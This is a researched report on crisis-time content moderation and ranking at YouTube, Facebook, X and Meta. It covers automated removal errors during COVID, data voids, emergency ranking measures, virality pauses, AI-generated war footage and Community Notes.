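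The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts* reported that Meta responded to the disagreement by saying it had already reinstated the posts and would do nothing more because the Board had issued no formal recommendations.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic sent reviewers home regardless of how well moderation was going. That makes the period close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for reasons unrelated to the result.

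*Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why YouTube let its software remove more videos on its own, knowing that some would break no rule. Limiting the software to flagging what the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Like Meta later, it mostly withheld strikes when no person had reviewed the video.

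Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals for the last quarter before the full change and the first after it. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from those totals.

| YouTube videos | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
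| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but won twice as often in the second. This is good evidence that automated removals were less accurate, but it isn't conclusive, because YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals and the kinds of videos people uploaded may have changed during lockdown. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions, so older totals may not be comparable.

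YouTube's account of a normal quarter suggests that the reinstated videos were only a small part of the mistakes. Reviewers normally find that millions of videos flagged by the software break no rule, it said. With far fewer reviewers, removals rose by 5.3 million, but appeals restored only 161,000 videos. The software didn't remove everything it flagged, so these figures don't give an exact count of the mistakes. Still, a large share of the extra removals may have been permitted videos whose owners never appealed.

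Many of those removals affected few viewers. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that 44% of the videos removed that quarter had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Mohan cited this as proof of the software's speed, but the figures are not evidence that its decisions were correct, since it would have removed a permitted video just as early. By September, YouTube planned to bring back more human review.

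### Facebook without its reviewers

Facebook's numbers rose in some cases and fell in others. The table shows how many pieces of content, in millions, the company acted on under each rule. Those actions include removing a post and covering it with a warning. In August 2020, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and the company reported the figures for the first half of the year. The figures for the second half come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* and his report for the fourth quarter (2021). A dash marks a figure that the quarter's summary left out.

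| Content acted on, 2020 (millions) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 | – |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 | – |
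| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Tubefilter contrasted YouTube's over-removal with Facebook's under-removal, saying that removals had fallen by 79% for suicide content and by almost half for child abuse. But those percentages match the figures for Instagram. On Facebook, action rose slightly against child exploitation and more than doubled against hate speech.

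The falls show how much some automated removal depends on people, because software cannot match copies of an image until a reviewer has made a decision about that image. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, by then the company's head of integrity, explained that reviewers could not look at such graphic material at home, so Facebook brought a small number back into offices and had them start with the most dangerous posts, including live videos.

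Rosen attributed the recovery in suicide and self-injury content at the end of the year to the return of reviewers. The timing fits, but at least three other things affected the same numbers:

- Facebook had acted on 5.0 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019. The steepest fall, to 1.7 million, therefore came in a quarter when reviewers were at their desks until March.
- Some posts that the company acted on as graphic content in 2020 turned out to concern suicide or self-injury. Staff reclassified them after some manual review resumed that September, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024).
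- In the third quarter, Facebook began to remove more kinds of graphic suicide and self-injury content, which would have raised the count with any number of reviewers.

The hate speech figures are no easier to interpret. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes the increase to better detection in English and Spanish and to new automation in other languages, including Arabic and Burmese. On the press call, a French journalist asked whether people stuck at home were simply posting more hate. Rosen repeated that automation was the cause, but Facebook had not yet published an estimate of how much hate speech people were seeing, so he had no public figure to rule out the other explanation.

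The company was also changing how it ordered its review queue. Rosen had no exact figure for the loss of reviewers, but by August most reviewers were working again, largely from home. Without knowing how much reviewing was lost, outsiders can't tell how many removals or mistakes resulted from the loss.

### When appeals disappear

During the same months, Facebook often stopped offering appeals. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, but the company did not promise to look at the post again and did not count these complaints as appeals. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that appeals on Instagram fell to zero in the second quarter.

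Its figures for alleged terrorist content on Instagram show how this distorts the record. In the first quarter, Instagram acted on about 440,000 posts, users appealed about 8,100 of those decisions, and the company restored 690 posts, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter, it acted on more than 380,000 posts and restored 70. The share of posts restored fell by almost 90%, far more likely because mistakes went uncorrected than because Instagram made fewer of them.

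Facebook, by contrast, restored 533,000 posts in the second quarter that it had removed as terrorist content, all without an appeal, compared with 199,200 restorations of any kind in the first. The increase could reflect many more mistakes or a more thorough search for them. Rosen said staff had studied users' complaints in bulk and restored posts where they found a problem. *Restored content* (2022) explains that when Meta finds it wrongly removed one post, it restores every copy. So the 533,000 restorations might come from a few bad entries in a matching bank or from half a million separate errors.

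### Estimating the errors nobody reports

An error rate can't be calculated for either episode. If every reinstatement corrected a mistake, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos in the second quarter of 2020. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.7 million. The true number is probably between these figures, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but company data can't narrow the range.

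The evidence from October 2023 is even weaker. Appeals to the Board that users marked as related to the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled in the following weeks, which could reflect more posts, more removals or more mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) accuses Meta of systemic censorship of Palestinian content. Complaints and cases can show that a failure occurred and sometimes how, but they can't show how common it was among all the posts Meta handled. People in Gaza with no internet connection may also have been unable to complain.

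Missed harm is even harder to see. In the second quarter of 2020, when it was relying most on software, Facebook suspended its prevalence estimates for graphic content and adult nudity to concentrate on removals. Australia's online safety regulator told Axios that her agency had seen a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic, but she didn't say how the agency had measured this.

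To estimate both kinds of error, a platform has to take random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up, and have people label them without seeing the software's score. In the example at the start of this section, labelling 1,000 of the 30,000 removed posts would put precision at 53%, give or take three points, and would take about 17 hours at 60 posts an hour. Recall takes longer to estimate because only 4,000 of the 970,000 remaining posts are harmful. Reviewers would have to label about 24,000 posts to find 100 harmful ones, which would take 400 hours.

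Before lowering a threshold, the platform could learn most of what it needs to know by reviewing posts that score between the old threshold and the new one. Reviewing a random sample of 300 would take five hours of work and show that about 35% break the rule, to within about five percentage points. A company with thousands of reviewers can do that on the first day of a war. It would need a separate sample for each language, since an acceptable average could hide a very poor result in Palestinian Arabic, and it would have to repeat the sampling as the event changed.

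Reviewers can disagree about the labels. Those following the letter of Meta's rule might have marked the hospital video as correctly removed, while those following its purpose would have marked the removal as a mistake. The label could also depend on who posted a video. On 1 November 2023, an auditor would have had to record the removal of a kidnapping video as correct if a hostage's cousin had posted it to plead for her release, but as an error if an account on Meta's cross-check list had posted it with the same plea.

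## How do people intervene in ranking when news breaks?

Most posts about a breaking event violate no rules, so faster or stricter removal leaves most of what people see unchanged. The ranking system determines how many people see each of those posts, often before much reliable information exists. To correct the ranking, platforms have used editors to choose stories, staff to decide which publishers to favour, reviewers to check posts that are spreading quickly, and engineers to slow the spread of whole categories of posts.

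### Why the first hours go badly

Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Searches then jumped, but search engines had almost no good pages to show. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define a data void as a search term for which relevant material is scarce, missing or of poor quality. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society.

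Within hours, people with a political agenda exploited the gap with posts on Twitter and Reddit that linked the town, and then the gunman, to antifa, a loose left-wing movement. They chose those sites because search engines rely on them when nothing else is available, according to the two researchers' fuller report, published the following year and quoted at length in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019). They also used fake accounts to send journalists questions and misleading hints. Newsweek then ran an article about the rumour, whose headline attributed the rumour to far-right media. Search pages cut the headline short, so users saw only the part that blamed antifa. Because search engines give news sites more weight, the article also made the rumour easier to find.

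The first few results matter a great deal, since fewer than 3% of Bing searches reach the second page. A breaking-news void closes by itself once reporters publish, but until then it is harder for a search company to fix than a void around an outdated term, according to the 2019 report that Nieman Lab quotes. Golebiewski and boyd had argued in 2018 that removing misleading pages doesn't solve the problem, because new ones can easily surface if nothing better exists. The company's staff can reorder pages, warn users or wait, but they can't supply the missing facts.

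Sutherland Springs is a single case, and the account of it doesn't estimate how many searchers believed the rumour. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) offers broader evidence. It identifies periods when the supply of posts on a topic fell unusually far short of public interest, using Wikipedia as a proxy for interest. Among posts that linked to a news site with a credibility rating, the share linking to the most credible sites fell from 33.7% in normal periods to 20.8% in these periods on Facebook, and from 31.6% to 23.9% on Twitter. These figures leave out witness videos and text posts, which make up much of the early material about an attack.

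Social media ranking systems treat likes and shares as signs that people want a post, but these signals are unreliable when few people have seen it, as Hoptown Chronicle's *Facebook’s algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* explains. Suppose 10% of viewers would share each of several equally appealing posts. After 20 views, about one post in eight will have no shares and about one in eight will have four or more, purely by chance. If the system promotes the posts with the most shares, the lucky ones gain more viewers, who share them further. If each post instead had 2,000 views, luck would make little difference, because nearly every post would have a share rate between 8.7% and 11.3%. In the first minutes of an event, every post about it is new, and a false one can gain a lead before an accurate one exists.

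### Replacing editors with software

Facebook employed journalists to curate its Trending list of popular news stories from 2014 until Gizmodo reported claims that curators were suppressing conservative topics, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). On a Friday in August 2016, Facebook laid off the 19 curators and seven copyeditors and let software take over. By Sunday evening the list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed there until Monday morning, and the article gained 200,000 likes, according to the Atlantic report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*.

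An editor would probably have stopped the article. The Washington Times (2016) noted that it came from a partisan site and misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had kept some people on the feature, but their job was to remove topics that weren't news, such as the hashtag "lunch", which trends every midday. Someone who checks only whether a topic refers to a news event can easily approve a false report of one.

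The Washington Post began recording the list every hour and found more fake stories, according to Fortune (2016). The list had also promoted a story from a site that called the September 11 attacks a hoax. But the Post started counting only after the editors had left, so nobody knows how much worse the list became. The editors had also controlled only one small panel. Facebook took the Kelly story off Trending on 29 August, but Poynter (2016) found that another page posted it on 10 September under a nearly identical headline and got 13,000 reactions and 2,700 shares.

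Facebook closed Trending in 2018, but other companies have since automated writing news summaries as well as choosing topics. In April 2024 X promoted a headline, apparently written by its chatbot Grok, that announced an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Users had been posting the claim, but no such strike had taken place. An editor could have read and rejected the article that Facebook's Trending software promoted, whereas Grok produced its headline from a burst of posts, with no underlying article to check.

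Later that year, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, Meta staff set the company's own assistant to decline questions about the shooting. They then updated it, but some of its answers still denied that the shooting had happened. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* lists the company's review of these answers in July 2024. Declining to answer is crude but quick, and it suits the first hours better than a confident guess. However, staff have to notice the event and decide when the facts are settled enough to lift the block.

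### Favouring chosen sources

Choosing publishers in advance saves staff from judging each story as it arrives. Since 2017, YouTube has shown a Breaking News shelf on its home page and a Top News shelf in search results, with videos from news organisations that it considers authoritative. In 2018, it responded to the data void in the first hours of major events by adding links to written articles, which reporters often publish before they can produce a reliable video.

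In 2021, Google introduced a notice telling users that the results for a search are changing quickly and that reliable sources may take time to appear. The notice does not change the ranking of misleading pages.

Such notices also depend on software detecting the gap. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined another Google banner, which warned of low-quality results, using searches that people online had urged others to make. The banner appeared for only 0.02% of these searches, and could come and go for the same search within a short time. Using broader definitions of a data void, the researchers identified up to 50 times as many results pages as the banner had flagged. They saw no banners after August 2024. Google may have improved its results enough to make the banner unnecessary, but the researchers couldn't confirm that.

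After the US presidential election of November 2020, while officials were still counting votes, Facebook's feed gave more weight to an internal score for publishers called news ecosystem quality. Deccan Herald reported that traffic rose for CNN, NPR and The New York Times, and that Facebook later confirmed it had reversed the change. However, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) cites an independent study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which suggested that a measure meant to make credible sources more visible had minimal effects. Both accounts could be right if a few large publishers gained while most hardly did.

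A platform can also make the void worse by showing less news of every kind. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that the changes reduced the visibility of news and suppressed low-quality sources most. After Meta reversed course in 2025, users reacted more to news, especially low-quality news. Showing less news may spare people some low-quality material on an ordinary day, but just after an attack it also hides the reports that would fill the void.

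### Checking posts as they take off

Another approach is to have people review posts once they start to spread. TikTok may send videos with many views back to moderators. Snapchat has gone further with Spotlight, its feed of public videos, where a person reviews a video before it can reach a large audience.

This kind of review needs surprisingly few people. González-Bailón and colleagues had data on every post that American adults re-shared on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021, about a billion in all. Some 12.1 million were re-shared at least 100 times, and 1.6% of those got at least a million views, which is about 900 posts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 75 hours, or about ten shifts. With a threshold of 100,000 views, there would be up to 9,500 posts a day, which would take about 100 shifts. These figures are averages for one country, and the daily workload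 would rise sharply during a surge, but a company with thousands of reviewers could manage it.

The approach works less well against a rumour that spreads through many small posts. Users started 89% of the widely re-shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and only 2.7% of those reached 100,000 views. A reviewer who saw only posts that reached that threshold would miss the other 97%, even if they all made the same claim. To catch the rumour, the platform would have to add up the views of every post repeating it, which requires a person or a system to recognise that the posts make the same claim.

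In October 2020, Facebook restricted the spread of a New York Post story about a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son while it checked the story's accuracy. Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, called this the first prominent use of the company's "viral content review system" and described the story as most likely fake. Reporters later authenticated some of the emails on the laptop, and in August 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook shouldn't have demoted the story. Meta also stopped demoting posts in the US that were awaiting a fact-check, according to Pitt Cyber.

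The system provided a delay, as designed, but the delay was too short for anyone to settle the question. An hour's pause is enough to establish whether a photograph of an explosion is five years old, but authenticating the emails took more than a year, and a temporary restriction amounts to a decision when verification takes that long.

### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

Facebook's "break the glass" measures, prepared for the same election, are the broadest documented intervention in a ranking system. There were 63, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). The public has descriptions of only 12, from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

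One measure, proportional demotion, removed the usual threshold. A post that software judged 30% likely to be hate speech or incitement lost 30% of its distribution, and one judged 90% likely lost 90%. This is gentler than removal, but it penalises every permitted post that scores 30%. Jackson writes that Facebook's internal messages described the measure as highly effective, but only if the company acted on low scores as well as high ones. Executives hesitated to do this but gradually agreed.

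Facebook also took all groups less than 21 days old out of its recommendations. Its software had trouble classifying groups in their first two weeks, and many groups claiming that the election had been stolen were newer than that. A rule based on age doesn't depend on identifying a group's topic, so it can work in an event nobody foresaw. But it also keeps useful new groups out of recommendations, such as those for neighbours looking for a missing child.

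Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, adds that Facebook limited the reach of live videos that might concern the election. He explains that staff introduced such measures in response to signals such as spikes in reported content. They gradually turned some off as those signals returned to earlier levels, but kept many others in place until the inauguration. Jackson gives dates for some of the measures. Facebook ended proportional demotion in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol. On 30 November it stopped demoting posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, but it restored that measure too, until the end of January.

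### Did the emergency changes work?

González-Bailón and colleagues looked for effects of the emergency measures by dividing the seven months into periods when Facebook was using many of them and periods when it was using few. The table shows how often people re-shared the average post, counting only posts with at least 100 re-shares.

| Period | Emergency measures | False posts | Political posts | All posts |
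|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July – 8 October 2020 | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October – 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 – 31 December | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When the measures began, re-shares of the average false post fell by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for posts in general. Widely shared false posts got about 50 million views a day in July and almost none just before the election on 3 November. Views jumped the day after the election and then declined again. In December, as Facebook withdrew the measures, the number of widely shared false posts rose roughly tenfold.

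The researchers think the simplest explanation for this pattern is that the measures worked, since interest in political rumours should rise as an election approaches. But the decline had begun in July, three months before the period of intense measures. The researchers suspect that Facebook was also making unannounced changes. The academics on the team, which included Meta employees, asked the company for more details of the measures but did not get them.

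The way they identified falsehoods may also exaggerate the fall. They counted a post as false only if fact-checkers had rated it false, and Facebook chose which posts to show fact-checkers partly by signals that were probably related to reach. If a measure kept a false post from spreading, fact-checkers may have been less likely to see it, and an unrated post would not have been counted.

Even if the measures worked as a whole, it isn't clear which ones to keep. "We can't really say which one of them mattered," David Lazer, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern University's *Misinformation spread differently than most content on Facebook during the 2020 election*. A crisis team choosing among 63 options would need to know this, particularly because some, such as the limits on groups, had drawbacks that Facebook later decided were too great.

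Rosen denies that withdrawing the measures contributed to the attack on the Capitol, and holds the rioters and those who incited them responsible. The evidence on views can't settle that dispute, but it does point to a weakness in using falling reports as the reason to stop. The drop in reports showed that pressure on reviewers had eased at the time, but the next flashpoint was already scheduled, because Congress was due to certify the result on 6 January.

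Fewer views also don't necessarily mean fewer people misled. In three experiments during the same election, researchers changed volunteers' feeds for three months. This strongly affected what the volunteers saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Five other social scientists later objected in a letter to *Science* that one of these studies had not accounted for the emergency measures, which changed the ordinary feed used for comparison. The experiments also measured opinions that people had formed over years, whereas a false rumour about who committed an attack may cause harm within a few hours if a few hundred people are ready to act on it.

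### Automatic pauses on fast-rising posts

Facebook's staff chose when to use their emergency measures. In 2020 the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, proposed an automatic version, which Engadget reported in *Facebook is reportedly testing a ‘virality circuit breaker’ to stop misinformation*. If a post's views and shares rose very steeply, the platform's software would stop recommending it until a moderator had looked at it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* argues for this by comparing it to the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. Unlike traders, who know when an exchange has halted a share, a user whose post stops spreading may never find out why.

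In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues estimated what such a measure might achieve. They started with 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election, in which analysts had identified 430 false or misleading stories as they emerged. From these they extracted bursts of activity that lasted at least an hour, and kept the 454 that their model could reproduce, which contained 10.5 million posts.

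The model works in steps of five minutes. It gives each story a level of virality, *v*, which represents how visible the story is on Twitter. Whenever people post about it, *v* rises with the number of their followers, and it fades as users lose interest or have already seen the story. The expected number of posts in the next five minutes is

posts = exp(α + β × *v*)

where α sets the background level of discussion and β sets how strongly visibility leads to more posts. The researchers estimated these values separately for each burst. They then ran the bursts again with an intervention and counted how many posts remained.

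| Simulated intervention | Median fall in posts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every post on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Remove every post on the story after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Reduce virality by 10%, starting after 4 hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
| Nudge users so that sharing falls by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% | 2.3–23% |
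| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

A 10% reduction in visibility does almost as much as deleting everything partly because the formula is exponential. If α is 0 and β × *v* is 5, the model predicts 148 posts in the next five minutes. Reducing *v* by 10% lowers that to 90, a fall of 39%. The simulation also applies the reduction at every step. If each reduced value carries over to the next step, only 28% of the original visibility is left after an hour, even before any natural fading. Showing a post to 10% fewer people just once would be a much weaker intervention.

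These estimates also assume that the platform acts on every false story. If it recognised only one in five, the 45% reduction would shrink to about 9%. For this reason, the researchers concluded that no single measure is likely to be enough at a realistic level, and tested combinations.

The modest combination slows 5% of stories after two hours, removes a fifth of those after four hours, and includes the 10% nudge and bans for repeat offenders. Even deleting 5% of stories immediately would cut total posts by only about 5% on average, so most of the 53.3% reduction must come from the nudge and the bans. The result is therefore weak evidence for pauses. The paper's estimate of 30% for the effect of the account removals Twitter had already made by early 2021 is also doubtful, because it lies outside the paper's own interval of 10.2% to 22.7%.

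The model has two other limitations when applied to an attack or a riot. According to the paper, it would probably fail for a story with heavy news coverage, which breaking events nearly always get. The paper also left out the long-running claims about Dominion voting machines. The model counts every post that matches a story's search terms, so some of the posts it removes would be corrections. Nobody has tested its predictions on a live platform; a test would have required Twitter to change its service for millions of people.

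### The footage of Charlie Kirk's killing

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as he spoke at a university in Utah. Audience members were filming, and close-up videos were online within minutes. By the time doctors pronounced him dead about two hours later, videos of the shooting had over 11 million views on X, according to a New York Times count that Poynter cites.

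Many of those viewers had not looked for the footage. Semafor reported that ranking systems pushed it into people's "For You" feeds within minutes. X, TikTok and Facebook play videos automatically as users scroll unless the platform has marked them as restricted, so until the clip was marked, it could start playing before a person knew what it was. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the clip was still appearing in feeds the next morning and was among the top results when CNN searched Instagram for Kirk's name.

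This case differs from Sutherland Springs because the videos were real, so favouring reliable publishers would not have shown them to be false. Most large news organisations had chosen not to broadcast the moment of the shooting, but Fortune (2025) observed that such decisions matter less when anyone can upload a video immediately.

Everyone at the platforms must have known about the Charlie Kirk shooting within the hour, so the failure was not one of detection. Meta's rules already allowed the footage with a warning label and kept it from users who gave their age as under 18, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Widespread availability of graphic Charlie Kirk shooting video shows content moderation challenges*. Staff could label the first clips without settling a difficult question about truth or intent, but they had to apply the label to every copy, including slow-motion versions, several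 camera angles and edits with added graphics. Nearly two days after the shooting, Semafor was still finding copies without labels on X, Bluesky and Threads.

A temporary pause would have suited this case better than it suited the laptop story. Staff could have stopped recommending unlabeled videos about Kirk while still letting people watch them if they searched for them or followed the uploader. This would also have held back harmless clips of his speeches for a few hours. Ofcom proposed a similar measure in 2025 for posts that may be illegal.

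The evidence on what else ranking promoted is weaker. Digital Journal reported a campaign group's count of 52 million views on X for posts celebrating the killing, which the group's head cited as evidence against the platforms' algorithms. Without a figure for posts that condemned or mourned the killing, the count can't show that the ranking system favoured the celebrations. People may also have shared them in disgust. Michigan Public (2025) described how speculation about the suspect's motives also spread, and by then Meta had fewer means of slowing it. In January 2025 the company told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

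### Delay, favouritism and secrecy

Any measure that slows fast-rising posts will also slow true ones. If 1,000 posts trigger a half-hour pause on the day of an attack and 50 of them are harmful, 950 permitted posts are also delayed by half an hour. That delay hardly matters for a clip of a football goal, but it can make a witness's warning useless. A paused post stays up and still reaches the uploader's followers, but as with the two war videos that Meta restored but did not recommend, this helps established reporters more than bystanders with few followers. A platform could reduce the harm by reviewing paused posts from the affected area first and by ending each pause automatically if nobody reviews the post in time. Ending pauses automatically would let unreviewed posts spread, which is safer for eyewitness evidence but increases the danger from propaganda.

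Favouring established publishers carries a similar bias. A large news organisation may be hours behind a local website or a witness, and it can also be wrong or careless, as Newsweek's headline was. The strongest argument for favouring them anyway is that in the first hours the ranking system already tends to favour whoever posted early or knows how to attract attention, including the people who targeted Sutherland Springs. A separate shelf of news reports seems fairer than demoting everyone else, because it adds reliable material without hiding a witness's post, but it is less effective because users can scroll past it.

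Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Outsiders know about Facebook's measures in 2020 mainly through leaks, and Platformer learned of Meta's 2025 instruction to its ranking teams from sources and an internal document. Jackson argues that research on a platform's effects shouldn't depend on what the platform agrees to disclose. A company can fairly withhold exact thresholds, because manipulators would keep their posts just below them, but that reason doesn't apply to the dates when it switches measures on and off. If Facebook had published those dates for each of the 63 measures, manipulators would have learned little of use after the election, and researchers could have compared the dates with the daily views of false posts.

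## Do fact-checks and user-written notes arrive in time?

Many false posts about a breaking event don't violate any rules, so platforms leave them up and try to attach a correction. Professional fact-checkers write some corrections, and users write others through Community Notes. X began testing notes in 2021, and Meta introduced them in the United States in 2025, when it stopped using professional fact-checkers there. A correction mainly helps people who see the post after the correction is attached, and notes on X have typically taken most of a day or longer to appear.

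### How a fact-check reaches a post and its copies

Outside the United States, Meta works with independent organisations such as the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). A fact-check goes through four steps:

1. Software looks for posts that may be false and puts them in a queue for fact-checkers, who can also find posts themselves.
2. A fact-checker researches the claim and may rate the post "false", "altered" or "partly false".
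3. Meta adds a notice to the post and tells the person who posted it. It may also demote the post, stop recommending it and reject it as an advertisement.
4. Software gives the same rating to identical and nearly identical posts, which Meta calls fanning out.

Some of Meta's systems temporarily demote a post while it waits for a fact-checker, and others only add it to the queue, depending partly on the country and language. In a surge, this demotion may be the only step that takes effect while the post is still spreading.

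Applying a fact-check to matching posts lets one fact-checker correct thousands of copies. Like hash matching, though, it can miss altered copies or wrongly flag posts that show the same picture to debunk it.

### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began air strikes on Iran, a Facebook page posted a 23-second AI-generated video of ruined buildings and smoke, overlaid with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page had 161,000 followers and claimed to be a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views, although unrealistic white birds flew through the scene and several commenters pointed out that it was fake.

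The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how Meta missed the video. Six users reported the post nine times in total, but software did not prioritise it for human review. On the day it appeared, a misinformation classifier also sent it to the fact-checkers' queue, where nobody opened it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than fact-checkers can review. In the Christchurch case, by contrast, the software had failed to recognise the video.

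AFP identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated, and the stills it published match frames of the Facebook video. The Board thought Meta's narrow matching might explain why the Facebook post received no rating, since text added to the picture may have prevented a match. Weeks later, the Board's researchers found several other versions on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

Meta's crisis protocol was active throughout. The company had designated Israel in October 2023 and Iran at the start of the war. It had also declared the conflict a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral claims. But its automated systems still assessed the video with their usual models and thresholds. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

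Meta could also have labelled the video without a fact-checker. It has three labels for manipulated media:

| Label | When Meta applies it |
|---|---|
| AI Info | Automatically, if an image file carries a standard marker of AI generation; for video and audio, if the user discloses it or in-house staff decide to |
| High Risk | After in-house review, if altered media is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter |
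| High Risk AI | After in-house review, if the same conditions apply and there is reliable evidence of AI |

A user who presents a fake video as live war footage is unlikely to disclose that it is fake, so the post would get a label only if someone escalated it, and nobody did. The Board found that such escalations are rare and that the system could not handle the amount of AI-generated material in a conflict.

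### Meta's position and its response

Meta argued that the video did not qualify for removal. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. No outside partner had warned Meta about the video or the claim. Its policy staff first examined the post five months after it appeared, once the Board had selected the case, and decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

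In March 2026 the Board agreed that the video could stay up but ruled that it should have had a High Risk AI label. It objected that Meta had treated the lack of a warning from partners as settling whether the video was harmful, especially since many partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive. Some members thought a label was not enough, because Meta's labels for manipulated media do not demote a post. A "false" rating from a fact-checker would probably have demoted the video.

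It is unclear how much an earlier label would have helped, because the decision does not break down the 700,000 views by day. If most came on 15 June, a label the next morning would have come too late for most viewers.

Investigating the page might have worked faster than checking the video, because Meta could have done it without establishing what had happened in Haifa. When the Board asked who ran the page, Meta found that the page's administrators had broken rules on false identity and artificial engagement. It disabled three accounts, which removed both the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through a Facebook programme.

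The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, says in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the company refused to write a separate standard for AI-generated content. Meta said it was partly carrying out three recommendations, on content credentials, detection and watermarks, and was assessing whether two others were feasible, including one to apply the High Risk labels far more often.

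The remaining recommendation was to stop depending on outside partners to identify dangerous falsehoods. Meta replied that it already did this, in part by working with experts before critical events to prepare lists of "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims". Mansour objected that these lists cover only crises that Meta can predict. A list prepared in advance could not have included the false name given to the Southport attacker.

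Meta gave a similar explanation for leaving up the fake video of a Scottish councillor that the Board ruled on in September 2026. It told the Board that no trusted partner had flagged the video, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. By then, Meta had made few changes to its AI labels. The Board has asked Meta to prioritise likely AI-generated posts for review when users report them. It also wants posts with High Risk labels ranked lower in people's feeds, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports. Meta has 60 days to respond.

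### How Community Notes chooses a note

A Community Note begins when a contributor, a user who has signed up to write and rate notes, writes a short explanation, which at Meta must include a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note, and the software shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. On X, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, members of X's Community Notes team. Until the software finds agreement, it classifies the note as "Needs More Ratings" and most users can't see it.

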